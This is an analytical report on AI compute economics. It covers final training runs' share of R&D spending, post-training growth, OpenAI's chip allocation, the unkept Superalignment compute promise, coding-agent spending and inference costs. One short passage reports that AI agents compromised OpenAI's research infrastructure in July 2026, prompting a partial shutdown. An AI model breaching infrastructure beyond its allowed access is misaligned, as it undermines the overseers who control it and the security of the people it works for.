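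Use of synthetic data is growing too. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, says in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that it trained this model on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as the previous version. In one kind of task, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. The program's own tests check the result.

It isn't always obvious which compute belongs to a final run. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them. The specialists directly helped produce the released model, so their training counts as part of its final run, even though each could be mistaken for an unreleased model.

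Technical reports usually give only the compute used for the final run. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) is unusually clear that its table of GPU-hours excludes tests, discarded runs, retries, experimental branches and the compute used to translate data.

### OpenAI's final runs in 2024

Epoch AI compared the $5 billion OpenAI spent on R&D compute in 2024 with the cost of training the models OpenAI released or announced from April 2024 to March 2025, assuming a one-quarter lag between spending and release. The count includes GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, the video model Sora Turbo, the reasoning models from o1-preview to the December preview of o3, and updates to GPT-4o such as its image generator.

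GPT-4.5 was by far the largest item. Epoch AI had better evidence about the model's cluster and training schedule than about the number of operations used in training, so it multiplied the number of chips by the training time and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The midpoints of its ranges, about 63,000 H100s, 122 days and $2.12, give a cost of about $390 million. If the errors in the three inputs are independent, the 80% range is roughly $200 million to $750 million. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses $200 million as an illustration in the main text, but a note gives a figure closer to the midpoint estimate, slightly below the roughly $500 million for xAI's Grok 4.

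For the other models, Epoch AI estimated operations and converted them to dollars. Its range for GPT-4o is 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would cost about $50 million at the midpoint, assuming 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. Its range for Sora Turbo is 10²⁴ to 10²⁶. Epoch AI assumed that training the reasoning models took 1 to 30% as much compute as training the models they were built on, and that the updates to GPT-4o took 1 to 100% as much as the original.

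These runs cost about $480 million in total, or 9.6% of R&D compute spending. GPT-4.5 accounts for roughly four-fifths of that, so the share depends heavily on what that model cost. If GPT-4.5 cost $200 million, the share would be 6%, and if it cost $750 million, the share would be 17%. Even with the largest cluster, the longest run and the highest price, GPT-4.5 would have cost $1.19 billion and the share would be 26%, so final runs were a minority of the spending on any reasonable assumptions.

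The share also depends on the shift between the spending and release periods. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 from May to September 2024, but it released the model in early 2025. Comparing 2024 spending with 2024 releases would leave out GPT-4.5 and reduce the share to about 2%.

The share may have been lower in 2025. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5, released that August, used fewer operations in its final run than GPT-4.5. If it also cost no more than $390 million, that was less than 4% of the $10.6 billion that Microsoft charged OpenAI for R&D in 2025. GPT-5 may have cost more per operation, because reinforcement learning uses chips inefficiently, but even twice that amount would be about 7%. OpenAI's other models would add to the share.

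### MiniMax and Z.ai

Denain and Wu then applied the same method to MiniMax and Z.ai. They converted operations to dollars using the formula and the ranges for price and utilisation given earlier. If a company released both a base model and a version built on it, they counted the base model's training once. They left out models that a company served to customers without a public release, and they think this omission makes little difference.

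| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending period | Jan–Dec 2024 | Oct 2024–Sep 2025 | Jul 2024–Jun 2025 |
| Release period | Apr 2024–Mar 2025 | Jan–Dec 2025 | Oct 2024–Sep 2025 |
| R&D compute spending | $5.0 billion | about $180 million | probably over $290 million |
| Final runs' share | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Cost of final runs | $480 million | about $41 million | probably over $35 million |

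The shares come from Denain and Wu, and the last row is calculated from them. Z.ai's total assumes at least half of the $216 million it spent on R&D compute in 2024 fell in the second half of the year. Its true share is probably a little below 12.3%, because its disclosed R&D compute excludes hardware it owns or leases.

MiniMax's higher share depends on its video model, Hailuo 02. Moving the estimate for that model from the bottom of its range ($5 million) to the top ($51 million) raises MiniMax's share from about 15% to about 41%. Leaving out the whole Hailuo family reduces the share to 12.2%, with a 90% range of 6.4 to 23.5%, which is close to the figures for OpenAI and Z.ai.

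But that calculation removes Hailuo's final training and keeps its experiments in the total, so 12.2% is too low for the rest of the company. Hailuo brought in 32.7% of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. If it also accounted for the same share of R&D compute, final runs would be about 18% of the remaining R&D compute. MiniMax therefore probably spends a larger share on final runs than OpenAI did, but the difference could be small.

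### Why a share of dollars overstates experiments

All three percentages are shares of total R&D spending in dollars. Experiments took a smaller share of computing operations than of dollars, because they do less computation per chip-hour than a large, carefully planned run. Microsoft AI reports that the final pretraining run for its model reached 90% "goodput", meaning it took only a little longer than it would have without failures or slowdowns. Overheads came to 51 hours over about three weeks on about 8,000 chips. A team testing new code on many small jobs can't expect goodput close to that level.

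The size of the correction depends on how many operations a dollar buys outside final runs, compared with a dollar spent on them:

- final runs' share of operations = s / (s + (1 − s) × r)

Here, s is the share of dollars that went to final runs, and r is the ratio of operations per dollar. Nobody has published r for these companies, so the values below are only examples.

| Final runs' share of | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
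|---|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 10% | 23% | 12% |
| Operations, if r is one-half | 18% | 37% | 22% |
| Operations, if r is one-third | 24% | 47% | 30% |

For final runs to make up half of OpenAI's R&D operations, its other R&D work would have to get only about a ninth as many operations per dollar as the final runs did. This is hard to believe, since that other work included large jobs as well as small tests. At MiniMax, the ratio would only have to be about three-tenths, so it is less certain that final runs made up less than half of its R&D operations.

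Reinforcement learning, like experiments, has low utilisation, so the gap in utilisation between final runs and experiments should narrow as reinforcement learning takes up more of the final run.

Operation counts can be misleading even in experiments. Microsoft AI tested an alternative to its current model design. The current model would have needed 3% more operations to match the alternative but 18% less training time, so the team kept the current design.

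### Do followers need fewer experiments?

If a leading developer spends 90% of its R&D compute finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answers could in theory build a similar model for a small fraction of the cost. Denain and Wu tested whether final runs make up a larger share of R&D spending at companies behind the frontier, which should be able to skip many experiments.

MiniMax seems to fit the prediction. Anthropic says MiniMax used more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models, which is evidence that it learned from a leader. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's.

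The MiniMax result is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the gap between MiniMax and OpenAI comes from Hailuo, MiniMax's video model, and conversations with Claude probably didn't save MiniMax many experiments on video. For MiniMax's other models, OpenAI's share is well within the plausible range.

More precise figures for these three companies wouldn't answer the question either, because with only one leader and two followers, other differences between the companies could explain the result. The periods differ by up to nine months, at a time when training methods were changing quickly. The businesses also differ, since MiniMax makes video and consumer apps, while Z.ai earned most of its revenue from installing models for customers.

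The share of R&D compute spending that goes to final runs is also a poor measure of what a follower saves by copying, because copying can make final runs cheaper too. If a follower halved its spending on both experiments and final runs, the share would stay the same. MiniMax spent about $140 million on R&D compute outside final runs, roughly a thirtieth of what OpenAI spent. That could reflect borrowed knowledge, a smaller budget or less capable models. A better test would compare what a leader and a follower each spent to reach the same level of capability.

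Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at how much followers can save by copying. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several companies produced their own within months, some with several times less training compute. But knowing that something is possible doesn't tell a company how to do it. A team of academics needed about seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so whatever they have learned from others, they still need to run experiments of their own.

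Training on a stronger model's answers, often called distillation, seems to save more compute. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that it can cut the compute needed for broadly similar capabilities several-fold. About 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek's R1 model to a smaller one, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude. But very small models retain much less of the stronger model's ability, and a developer that is catching up probably still has to build its own tasks and do its own reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well across many kinds of work.

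There is perhaps an 80% chance that followers need substantially fewer experiments than leaders to reach a given level of capability. The evidence is mostly the speed of imitation and the success of distillation, and the three budget shares add very little.

### Post-training against pretraining

Until about September 2024, developers of most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek's V3 model, from December 2024, was an extreme case. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, 119,000 for training the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 for post-training, which is 0.2% of the total. V3 learned part of its reasoning from DeepSeek's R1 models, so some of the work was done in training those models. R1-Zero, an early version of R1, took about 100,000 GPU-hours of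 reinforcement learning, or nearly 4% of V3's pretraining total.

Reasoning models made post-training a much better investment. Epoch AI estimated that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and cost far less because post-training started out so small. It also estimated that the new methods could match a model's earlier performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In its example, a developer that once spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same result by cutting pretraining to $20 million and leaving post-training at $2 million. Post-training's share of the total would rise from 1% to 9%.

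SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so that 18 months of improvement came from post-training. The compute used for reasoning training grew about tenfold between o1 and o3, according to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, two tenfold increases would make it equal to pretraining.

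xAI may have reached that point with Grok 4 in July 2025. xAI wrote that it had used its cluster of 200,000 GPUs to run reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale". It also said that Grok 4 used ten times as much reinforcement learning compute as Grok 3, as reported by Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. A tenfold increase would match pretraining only if Grok 3's reinforcement learning had already used about a tenth as much compute as its pretraining.

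"Pretraining scale" could refer to operations, chip-hours or just the number of chips. The difference is large. If Grok 4's reinforcement learning used as many chip-hours as its pretraining, but at 10% utilisation rather than 25%, it accounted for only 29% of their combined operations.

The technical reports from 2026 show post-training becoming more elaborate. DeepSeek trained ten or more specialists for V4. Microsoft AI trained three: one for science and mathematics, one for coding with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. Its reinforcement learning runs lasted thousands of steps. Training several specialists multiplies the compute needed. If each of ten specialists needed as much reinforcement learning relative to pretraining as R1-Zero did, together they would add 38% to the chip-hours for pretraining, not counting the final stage that combines them.

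The highest published share is for Composer 2.5, which Cursor built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. According to Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend*, a graphic Cursor published at launch puts Cursor's own training at about 85% of the model's total compute. If the other 15% is Moonshot's original training, Cursor used more than five times as much compute as Moonshot did. But Cursor's training included further pretraining as well as reinforcement learning, so post-training made up less than 85% of the total.

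| Model | Reported figure | Measured in |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 2024 | Post-training 0.2% of the final run | GPU-hours |
| OpenAI's o-series, 2024 | Reasoning training 1–30% of the base model's compute (assumed) | Operations |
| Grok 4, 2025 | Reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale" | Not stated |
| Composer 2.5, 2026 | Cursor's own training about 85% of the total | Not stated |
| Indic-first model, 2026 | Post-training 34% of the recorded training | GPU-hours |

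Each row describes one model or family of models, and none gives a share of a company's budget. In the last row, *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* records about 53,200 GPU-hours, but this total omits the original pretraining of the existing model that the developers started from. Nearly all of the 34% went to training on example answers. Reinforcement learning took 763 GPU-hours, or 1.4% of the total.

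This evidence makes it very likely, perhaps 90%, that post-training takes more than a tenth of the chip-hours in the final runs of leading models in 2026. Whether it takes more than half is close to a guess. The figures for Grok 4 and Composer 2.5 are the best evidence that it can, but both companies were advertising how much reinforcement learning they had done.

Post-training compute can't keep growing much faster than pretraining compute. Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale* that the huge increases were possible only because reinforcement learning started from a very low base. Once reinforcement learning makes up much of a final run, another tenfold increase makes the whole run far larger. Epoch AI expected growth in reinforcement learning compute to slow at that point to about 4x a year, the rate for training compute as a whole. It also expected GPT-6, which OpenAI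 has since released, to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. Pretraining is still growing at other companies too. Cursor is working with SpaceXAI to train a much larger model from scratch, using ten times as much total compute as before.

This shift has little direct effect on a company's whole budget. If final runs take 10% of R&D compute spending and post-training is half of that, post-training accounts for only 5%. The experiments behind post-training could cost much more. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, says that pretraining still took most of the GPU-hours, but that the team ran each stage of post-training several times to find settings that worked. Researchers have less theory to guide them in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, so they have to experiment more. Testing the results also takes a lot of compute, because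 a reasoning model writes a long answer to each test question.

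## How chips are shared out among research teams

Most R&D compute goes to experiments and other work besides final training runs, so each developer has to decide which projects get it. The fullest public accounts come from OpenAI, where two research leaders rank projects and give large blocks of chips to the few they consider most important.

### Who decides at OpenAI

Top management decides how to split compute between research and products. Machine Heart's *What Is OpenAI Racing to Achieve Under Compute Constraints?* summarises an interview in which Greg Brockman described ranking OpenAI's priorities under a strict compute budget. The top two were a personal assistant and an agent that solves difficult problems at work, but OpenAI didn't have enough compute to support both. It had already moved compute from its video generator, Sora, to another branch of its models. *OpenAI’s executive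 exodus has one big winner* reports that Brockman has since gained influence and now controls all four arms of the company, so he and chief executive Sam Altman probably settle the split.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, decide how to divide chips within research. In Core Memory's *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Chen said that the two go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects every one to two months and rank them. About 500 people worked in research at the time. If R&D's share of OpenAI's chips matched its 56% share of compute spending in 2025, the average project would have had about 3,300 H100-equivalents at the end of that year. But the list includes both frontier models and small experiments, so few projects would have been close to the average. Chen said researchers are also "very creative" about making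 backroom deals with one another for GPUs.

By June 2026 the system had become more top-down. Chen explained in Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026) that each of three research divisions (pretraining, reinforcement learning, and alignment and post-training) gets large blocks of compute for three to five big bets. That makes 9 to 15 bets in all. Managers also get flexible pools of compute to spend on projects they believe in or to adjust the allocations set from above.

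### Large runs against small experiments

Suppose a company plans a training run that would occupy 20,000 chips for 100 days. Taking away 1,000 of those chips would make the run about five days longer and free enough chip time for 100 experiments, each using 100 chips for ten days. Whether this is a good trade depends on how many of the experiments would improve the next model, which nobody knows in advance. Managers may favour the large run because they would notice a delay to a flagship model but not the discoveries they missed.

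Chen told Core Memory that OpenAI uses more compute for exploration than for training the models it releases. This fits an estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024.

Exploratory research can still lose out when existing methods work well. Chen told Latent Space that colleagues questioned the early work on reasoning models because pretraining followed by post-training already worked. Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist, needed conviction to win the company's support for the research that led to o1.

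### Four ways to ration chips

The reasoning work is a good argument for central ranking, because leaders with enough authority could back an idea that most of their colleagues doubted. But central ranking requires a few people to judge far more projects than they can know well. Spending an hour on each of 300 projects would take seven and a half 40-hour weeks, about as long as the interval between rankings. Central ranking also puts long-term work at risk, because a project that needs two years to produce results goes through 12 to 24 rankings and can lose its chips in any of them.

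Fixed team quotas protect such work and let a team plan ahead. But a team that fears losing its quota has a reason to hold on to chips it doesn't need yet, and those chips sit idle while other teams wait.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its researchers use AI, shows how quickly chips can be reassigned when no such quota applies. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on a new model, Astra, to more secure environments because of evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement learning work OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. Allocation to other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra's share of the GPUs fell from about a quarter to about a tenth while the total fell by only 2%, so researchers evidently had plenty of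 other work waiting for chips.

A company can also use internal pricing, giving each team or researcher credits to spend on chips at a price that rises with demand. Teams then have a reason to release chips they don't need and to run less urgent jobs when the price is low. Large runs are hard to arrange this way. If 500 researchers have equal shares of 100,000 chips, each gets 200, so a 20,000-chip run needs 100 people to give up their whole share. Few would volunteer, even if the run would benefit the whole company.

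Meta has advertised a fourth measure, chips per researcher. The figure helps with recruiting, because researchers want to know whether they will be able to test their ideas. It is a poor rule for dividing chips, since some projects need thousands of times as many as others. A company can also raise the figure by hiring fewer people. On the assumptions above, OpenAI had about 2,000 H100-equivalents per member of its research staff at the end of 2025, but much of that would have been used for large runs that management had already chosen.

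OpenAI's current mix of large blocks and flexible pools of compute is probably a sensible compromise for a company that depends on a few expensive, risky projects. Its main weakness is that teams without a powerful sponsor can get very little compute, as happened to one of OpenAI's safety teams under an earlier version of the system.

### OpenAI's 20% promise

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI publicly promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years".

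The team never received anything close to that, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work cited in Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. At the time, OpenAI reviewed its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers who needed more between reviews could ask for "flex" compute. Management routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and others, including technology chief Mira Murati, took part in the decisions.

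According to a New Yorker investigation cited by Tech Brew, the team actually received around 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware. One per cent of OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2023 would have been about 1,000 H100-equivalents, or 40 for each of the roughly 25 people on the team when it closed.

The promise left both its schedule and its base unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last year. The base was fixed at the compute "secured to date", even though OpenAI's capacity was about to grow enormously. The table uses capacity at the end of 2023 as a stand-in for the base. The true base could have been smaller, because the promise came in July, or larger, if "secured" included chips OpenAI had ordered but not received.

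| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's capacity, H100-equivalents | 103,000 | 384,000 | 1,743,000 |
| Team's share if it had 20% of the 2023 base each year | 20% | 5.4% | 1.2% |
| Team's share if it had 5% of the 2023 base each year | 5% | 1.3% | 0.3% |

Even on the generous reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving the team only about 1% of its compute by the end of 2025. Many people probably took the promise to mean a fifth of the company's compute for four years, which would have been about 350,000 H100-equivalents by then.

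The evidence about what the team received comes mostly from anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. But Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and both reports describe a large shortfall. The team's share was very likely (perhaps 95%) far below 20% of the 2023 base. OpenAI could technically still have kept its promise by leaving most of the compute until the fourth year, but it disbanded the team in less than a year.

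Most of Kahn's sources said the team's access to compute got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive and then stopped taking part in the team's work, but one said the team had been short of compute from the start. Several thought only Sutskever had enough influence to win arguments over chips. He and Leike both left in May 2024. Leike complained about compute and also objected that "shiny products" had taken priority over safety. OpenAI said it had moved the remaining staff into its wider research arm. Holmes wrote in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that critics had good reason to doubt safety would get enough priority there.

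### What developers disclose about safety compute

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute in one week of July 2026. This is the most direct figure available now. If R&D took two-thirds of the company's compute, safety work used about 4% of the total.

Anthropic's 4% is probably more compute than OpenAI's 20%, because it is a share of a far larger total. Anthropic probably had between 1.5 million and 2.3 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter, and 4% of that is 60,000 to 92,000. The generous reading of OpenAI's promise comes to about 21,000. Anthropic's figure covers a single week, though, and depends on what the company counts as safety work. Research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, could count as either safety or product development.

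OpenAI says it shut down part of its training system on 20 July 2026, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and then restored it with tighter restrictions. From then until 6 August, most of the GPUs it allocated to reinforcement learning experiments on Astra-class models went to testing safety and security improvements. This shows that a developer can quickly move a lot of compute to safety in an emergency, but it doesn't show what share safety normally gets.

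### How much researchers use coding agents

Coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, now also take up part of the research budget. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day, and the 90th percentile was more than $7,000. OpenAI calculated these amounts at API prices, the list prices it charges developers. The figures include managers and support staff, so people who run experiments may typically use more.

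Agents also ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour workdays, or about 25 hours, for every human workday. This is equivalent to roughly one agent per person running around the clock. Before June, agents' total running time was less than people's working time. Running time is a poor measure of useful work, because more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that agents could complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

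Tunguz, an investor, notes that median spending was only $14 a day in late March, so it doubled about every 26 days until mid-August. But Willison (2026), in *Research acceleration*, describes a chart in which the median levelled off at around $150 to $165 a day in June and July, then climbed to about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the jump came when staff gained access to Astra. Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, allowed for such changes in the growth rate and found that use had recently been doubling about monthly.

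These changes are in dollars, and token prices also changed. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, an index of token prices fell from over $2 per million in June to 99 cents in early September. If the prices of the models OpenAI's researchers used fell as much, their token use grew by about twice the factor that their spending did, or by less if they switched to a more expensive model.

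### What the agents cost

List prices include a profit margin, which OpenAI doesn't pay when it uses its own models. Its compute margin on paying users was about 70% in October 2025, so it spent about 30 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue from them. The margin on coding agents could be quite different. List prices are also a poor guide to how much compute a task needs. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* describes a fleet of 100 agents that cost $1.3 million a month but could have cost about $300,000 with optimisation.

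Estimating the total also requires an average, which OpenAI's September report doesn't give. The median and 90th percentile imply an average of at least about $940 a day per person. It would be that low only if half the staff used nothing, the next 40% used $600 each and the top tenth used $7,000 each. If spending follows a lognormal distribution, which is common when there are a few very heavy users, the average is about $3,800 and the top tenth of users account for about three-quarters of the total.

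The table assumes 500 people, 250 working days a year and the earlier rough estimate of $29 billion of R&D compute for 2026. Its last column uses Udinmwen's report that top researchers were using up to $23,000 a day by November, and assumes that this figure is comparable with the $7,000 in August and that everyone's use grew by the same proportion.

| Annual rate | August, minimum | August, likely | November |
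|---|---|---|---|
| Average per person per day | $940 | $3,800 | $12,400 |
| Total at list prices | $120 million | $470 million | $1.5 billion |
| Share of R&D compute | 0.4% | 1.6% | 5% |
| Total at 30% of list prices | $35 million | $140 million | $460 million |
| Share of R&D compute | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.6% |

Coding agents therefore probably took only 1 or 2% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in August, and perhaps less. The staff count of 500 is the least certain input, because it dates from December 2025 and may leave out some people OpenAI now counts as researchers. With 1,000 people, the totals and shares would double.

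The 30% figure may understate what the agents cost OpenAI when chips are scarce. If a chip running an agent could have served a customer instead, OpenAI gives up the revenue from that customer, so the list price is a better measure of the cost. Running an agent on a chip that would otherwise be idle overnight costs little more than the electricity.

Monthly doubling can't last long. Even at 30% of list prices, agents would use up the whole $29 billion about eight months after August. Growth already appears to have slowed. Monthly doubling would have raised the 90th percentile from $7,000 to $56,000 by mid-November, but the reported figure was $23,000. OpenAI's November update also compares agent use with labour costs, a natural comparison for a company deciding how much agent use to pay for.

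Agents may affect the competition for chips more by helping people run experiments than by using tokens themselves. OpenAI says the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though the company also had much more compute than in 2025. If each researcher can prepare more experiments, more experiments will be waiting for chips at every review.

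## Growth in tokens served and the cost of reasoning and agents

Coding agents use little of OpenAI's research compute, but customers' use of them has become a major source of demand for inference. Google's products processed about 330 times as many tokens a month in May 2026 as two years earlier. Spending on inference has grown far more slowly, because many of these tokens cost very little to process.

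### Who counts which tokens

Google publishes two series of token counts. One covers all its products, including the AI summaries in Search, and the other covers its API, through which other companies' software uses Google's own models. The figures for all products come from Google (2025) and Thurrott's *Google I/O 2026 Kicks Off With AI Model, Coding, and Agent Updates* (2026). The API figures come from Rijo's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (2026) and are converted here from tokens per minute.

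| Trillion tokens a month | All Google products | Google API |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2024 | 9.7 | – |
| Q2 2025 | 480 | – |
| Q3 2025 | 980 | 300 |
| Q4 2025 | 1,300 | 430 |
| Q1 2026 | – | 690 |
| Q2 2026 | 3,200 | 950 |
| Q3 2026 | – | 1,380 |

Growth in Google's token total has slowed a lot. The total rose 49-fold in the year to May 2025 and a little under sevenfold the following year. API volume grew 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026. In the three quarters with both figures, the API made up about 30% of the total, assuming the total includes it. If the API's share is still about 30%, Google now processes around 4.6 quadrillion tokens a month.

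Google's API volume in late 2025 was 10 billion tokens a minute, or about 430 trillion a month. Tunguz mistakenly gives this as the yearly total.

The evidence for OpenAI is weaker. An undated blog post by Ifrah puts its volume at 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 650 trillion a month, which may or may not include ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) cites an estimate by the newsletter Exponential View that all providers together processed 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, about four times Google's volume at the time.

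Adding such figures together would count many tokens twice. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, and if they used another company's models, those tokens are also in that company's total. Google's API figure, by contrast, covers only Google's own models, so it leaves out tokens processed by Claude, which Google's cloud also sells.

Most totals also combine cheap input tokens with expensive output tokens. Some of the input is text that an agent has sent many times and the provider has stored, or "cached". EconoTimes' *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens* (2026) points out that such a count doesn't show revenue, because token prices depend on these differences. Neon processed 100 trillion API tokens within 16 days of its launch, equivalent to about 14% of Google's third-quarter API traffic.

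Figures for individual users can be just as hard to compare. Sam Altman said in June that OpenAI's heaviest internal user consumed about 100 billion tokens a month, according to TechNews' *奧特曼曝 OpenAI 內部 token 用量冠軍，每月消耗 1,000 億 token* (2026). But The Next Web reported that an OpenAI engineer, Peter Steinberger, had used 603 billion in 30 days by running about 100 coding agents. Altman may have left out Steinberger's open-source project, or cached input may be counted differently in the two figures.

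Steinberger's agents averaged about 176 million tokens each per 21 hours. Sacra describes about 950 Claude agents that searched biological data for 21 hours and used 210 million tokens in total, or about 220,000 each. The agents did different work, but an 800-fold gap suggests that their tokens were also counted differently.

### What one request costs

Epoch AI calculated how long chips take to answer a request, using the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model from Moonshot with 1 trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token. Epoch AI assumed a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips and requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. The times below are for the whole rack at its theoretical peak speed.

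In the first stage, called prefill, the model processes all 8,000 input tokens in parallel. The chips load the model's parameters from memory once and use them for every token, so arithmetic speed limits how fast this stage runs. At two operations per active parameter per token, the input requires about 5 × 10¹⁴ operations, which take about 0.7 milliseconds. Attention, the step that compares each token with the earlier ones, brings the time to about 1 millisecond.

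In the next stage, called decoding, the model writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every token, the chips load the active parameters from memory again. If the rack served only one user, this loading would take about 28 milliseconds in total for a 1,000-token answer. The arithmetic would take less than 1 millisecond, so the arithmetic units would be idle most of the time.

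Providers avoid this waste by batching, which means serving many users at once. Different users' tokens need different parameters, so with more than about 100 users the chips have to load nearly all 500 gigabytes at each step, which takes 0.87 milliseconds. But each load then produces one token for every user in the batch, so the cost per user is much lower. While the chips wait for memory, they can also start reading the next batch's input, a technique called chunked prefill. For a batch of B users, where B is more than about 100, the two limits are:

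- memory time ≈ 869 + 0.5B milliseconds
- arithmetic time ≈ 1.5B milliseconds

The batch takes as long as the longer of the two times. They are equal at about 870 users, when each request uses 1.5 milliseconds of the rack's time. A larger batch doesn't reduce the rack time per request any further, and it slows down everyone's answer.

Long contexts are expensive to serve because of the KV cache, where the model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written. Kimi's cache takes up about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens and 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000. The rack can hold nearly 3,000 of the larger caches, but its chips must reread a user's whole cache for every token they write. The arithmetic for attention also grows with the square of the input length. Epoch AI estimates that making the input 16 times as long cuts the number of output tokens a chip can produce by a factor of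 40. Kimi compresses its cache, so the drop could be larger for a model that doesn't.

An agent usually sends its entire history with each new call. With prompt caching, the provider keeps the KV cache from the previous call and processes only the new input. This avoids most of the prefill, but cached input still takes chip time because the chips have to read the stored cache as they generate each new token.

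Another common saving is speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. This can triple decoding speed at a given batch size, but it doesn't speed up prefill, so the overall gain is 1.6 to 2 times.

After comparing its calculations with 111 test runs, Epoch AI assumed that chips achieve 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory speed, with a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. Under these assumptions, the rack produces about 400,000 output tokens a second, enough for 400 of these requests. At $2 per H100-equivalent hour, the rack costs about $360 an hour, so each request costs 0.025 cents. A request with 128,000 input tokens would cost about 1 cent without caching.

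These costs are for a rack that always has a full batch. Moonshot charges $4 per million output tokens, or 0.4 cents for the output of the short request alone. Epoch AI guesses that this price is close to Moonshot's cost. If so, serving actually costs at least 16 times the calculated amount. The price may be so far above the calculated cost because Moonshot uses older chips, runs smaller batches or makes more profit than Epoch AI thinks.

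### A short answer, a chain of reasoning and an agent

The next table applies list prices from autumn 2026 to three tasks. *OpenAI API pricing in 2026* (Adi, 2026) lists GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, at $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, and GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20.

The calculation assumes an agent that works for three hours and makes 300 calls, averaging 80,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per call. The agent is modelled on Steinberger's agents, which each made about 106 requests an hour, averaging 79,000 tokens each. The calculation also assumes that 95% of the input comes from the cache at a tenth of the normal price.

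| Task | Tokens read | Tokens written | Luna | Opus 5.5 | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 1,000 | 300 | $0.0006 | $0.01 | $0.025 |
| Long chain of reasoning | 1,000 | 30,000 | $0.04 | $0.60 | $1.51 |
| Three-hour agent task | 24 million | 300,000 | $1.06 | $20 | $50 |

The chain of reasoning uses 24 times as many tokens as the short answer but costs 60 times as much at Opus prices, because nearly all the extra tokens are output. The agent uses almost 19,000 times as many tokens as the short answer but costs only about 2,000 times as much, because most of its tokens are cached input. Token counts alone therefore understate the relative cost of reasoning and greatly overstate that of agents.

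The agent's cost depends heavily on caching. The three hours would cost $33 with 80% of the input cached and $102 with no caching. Steinberger's bill suggests that $20 is about right. At standard speed, the 7.6 million requests would have cost about $300,000, or 4 cents each, which is $12 to $13 per agent for three hours on the older GPT-5.5. The faster service that Steinberger used cost more than four times as much.

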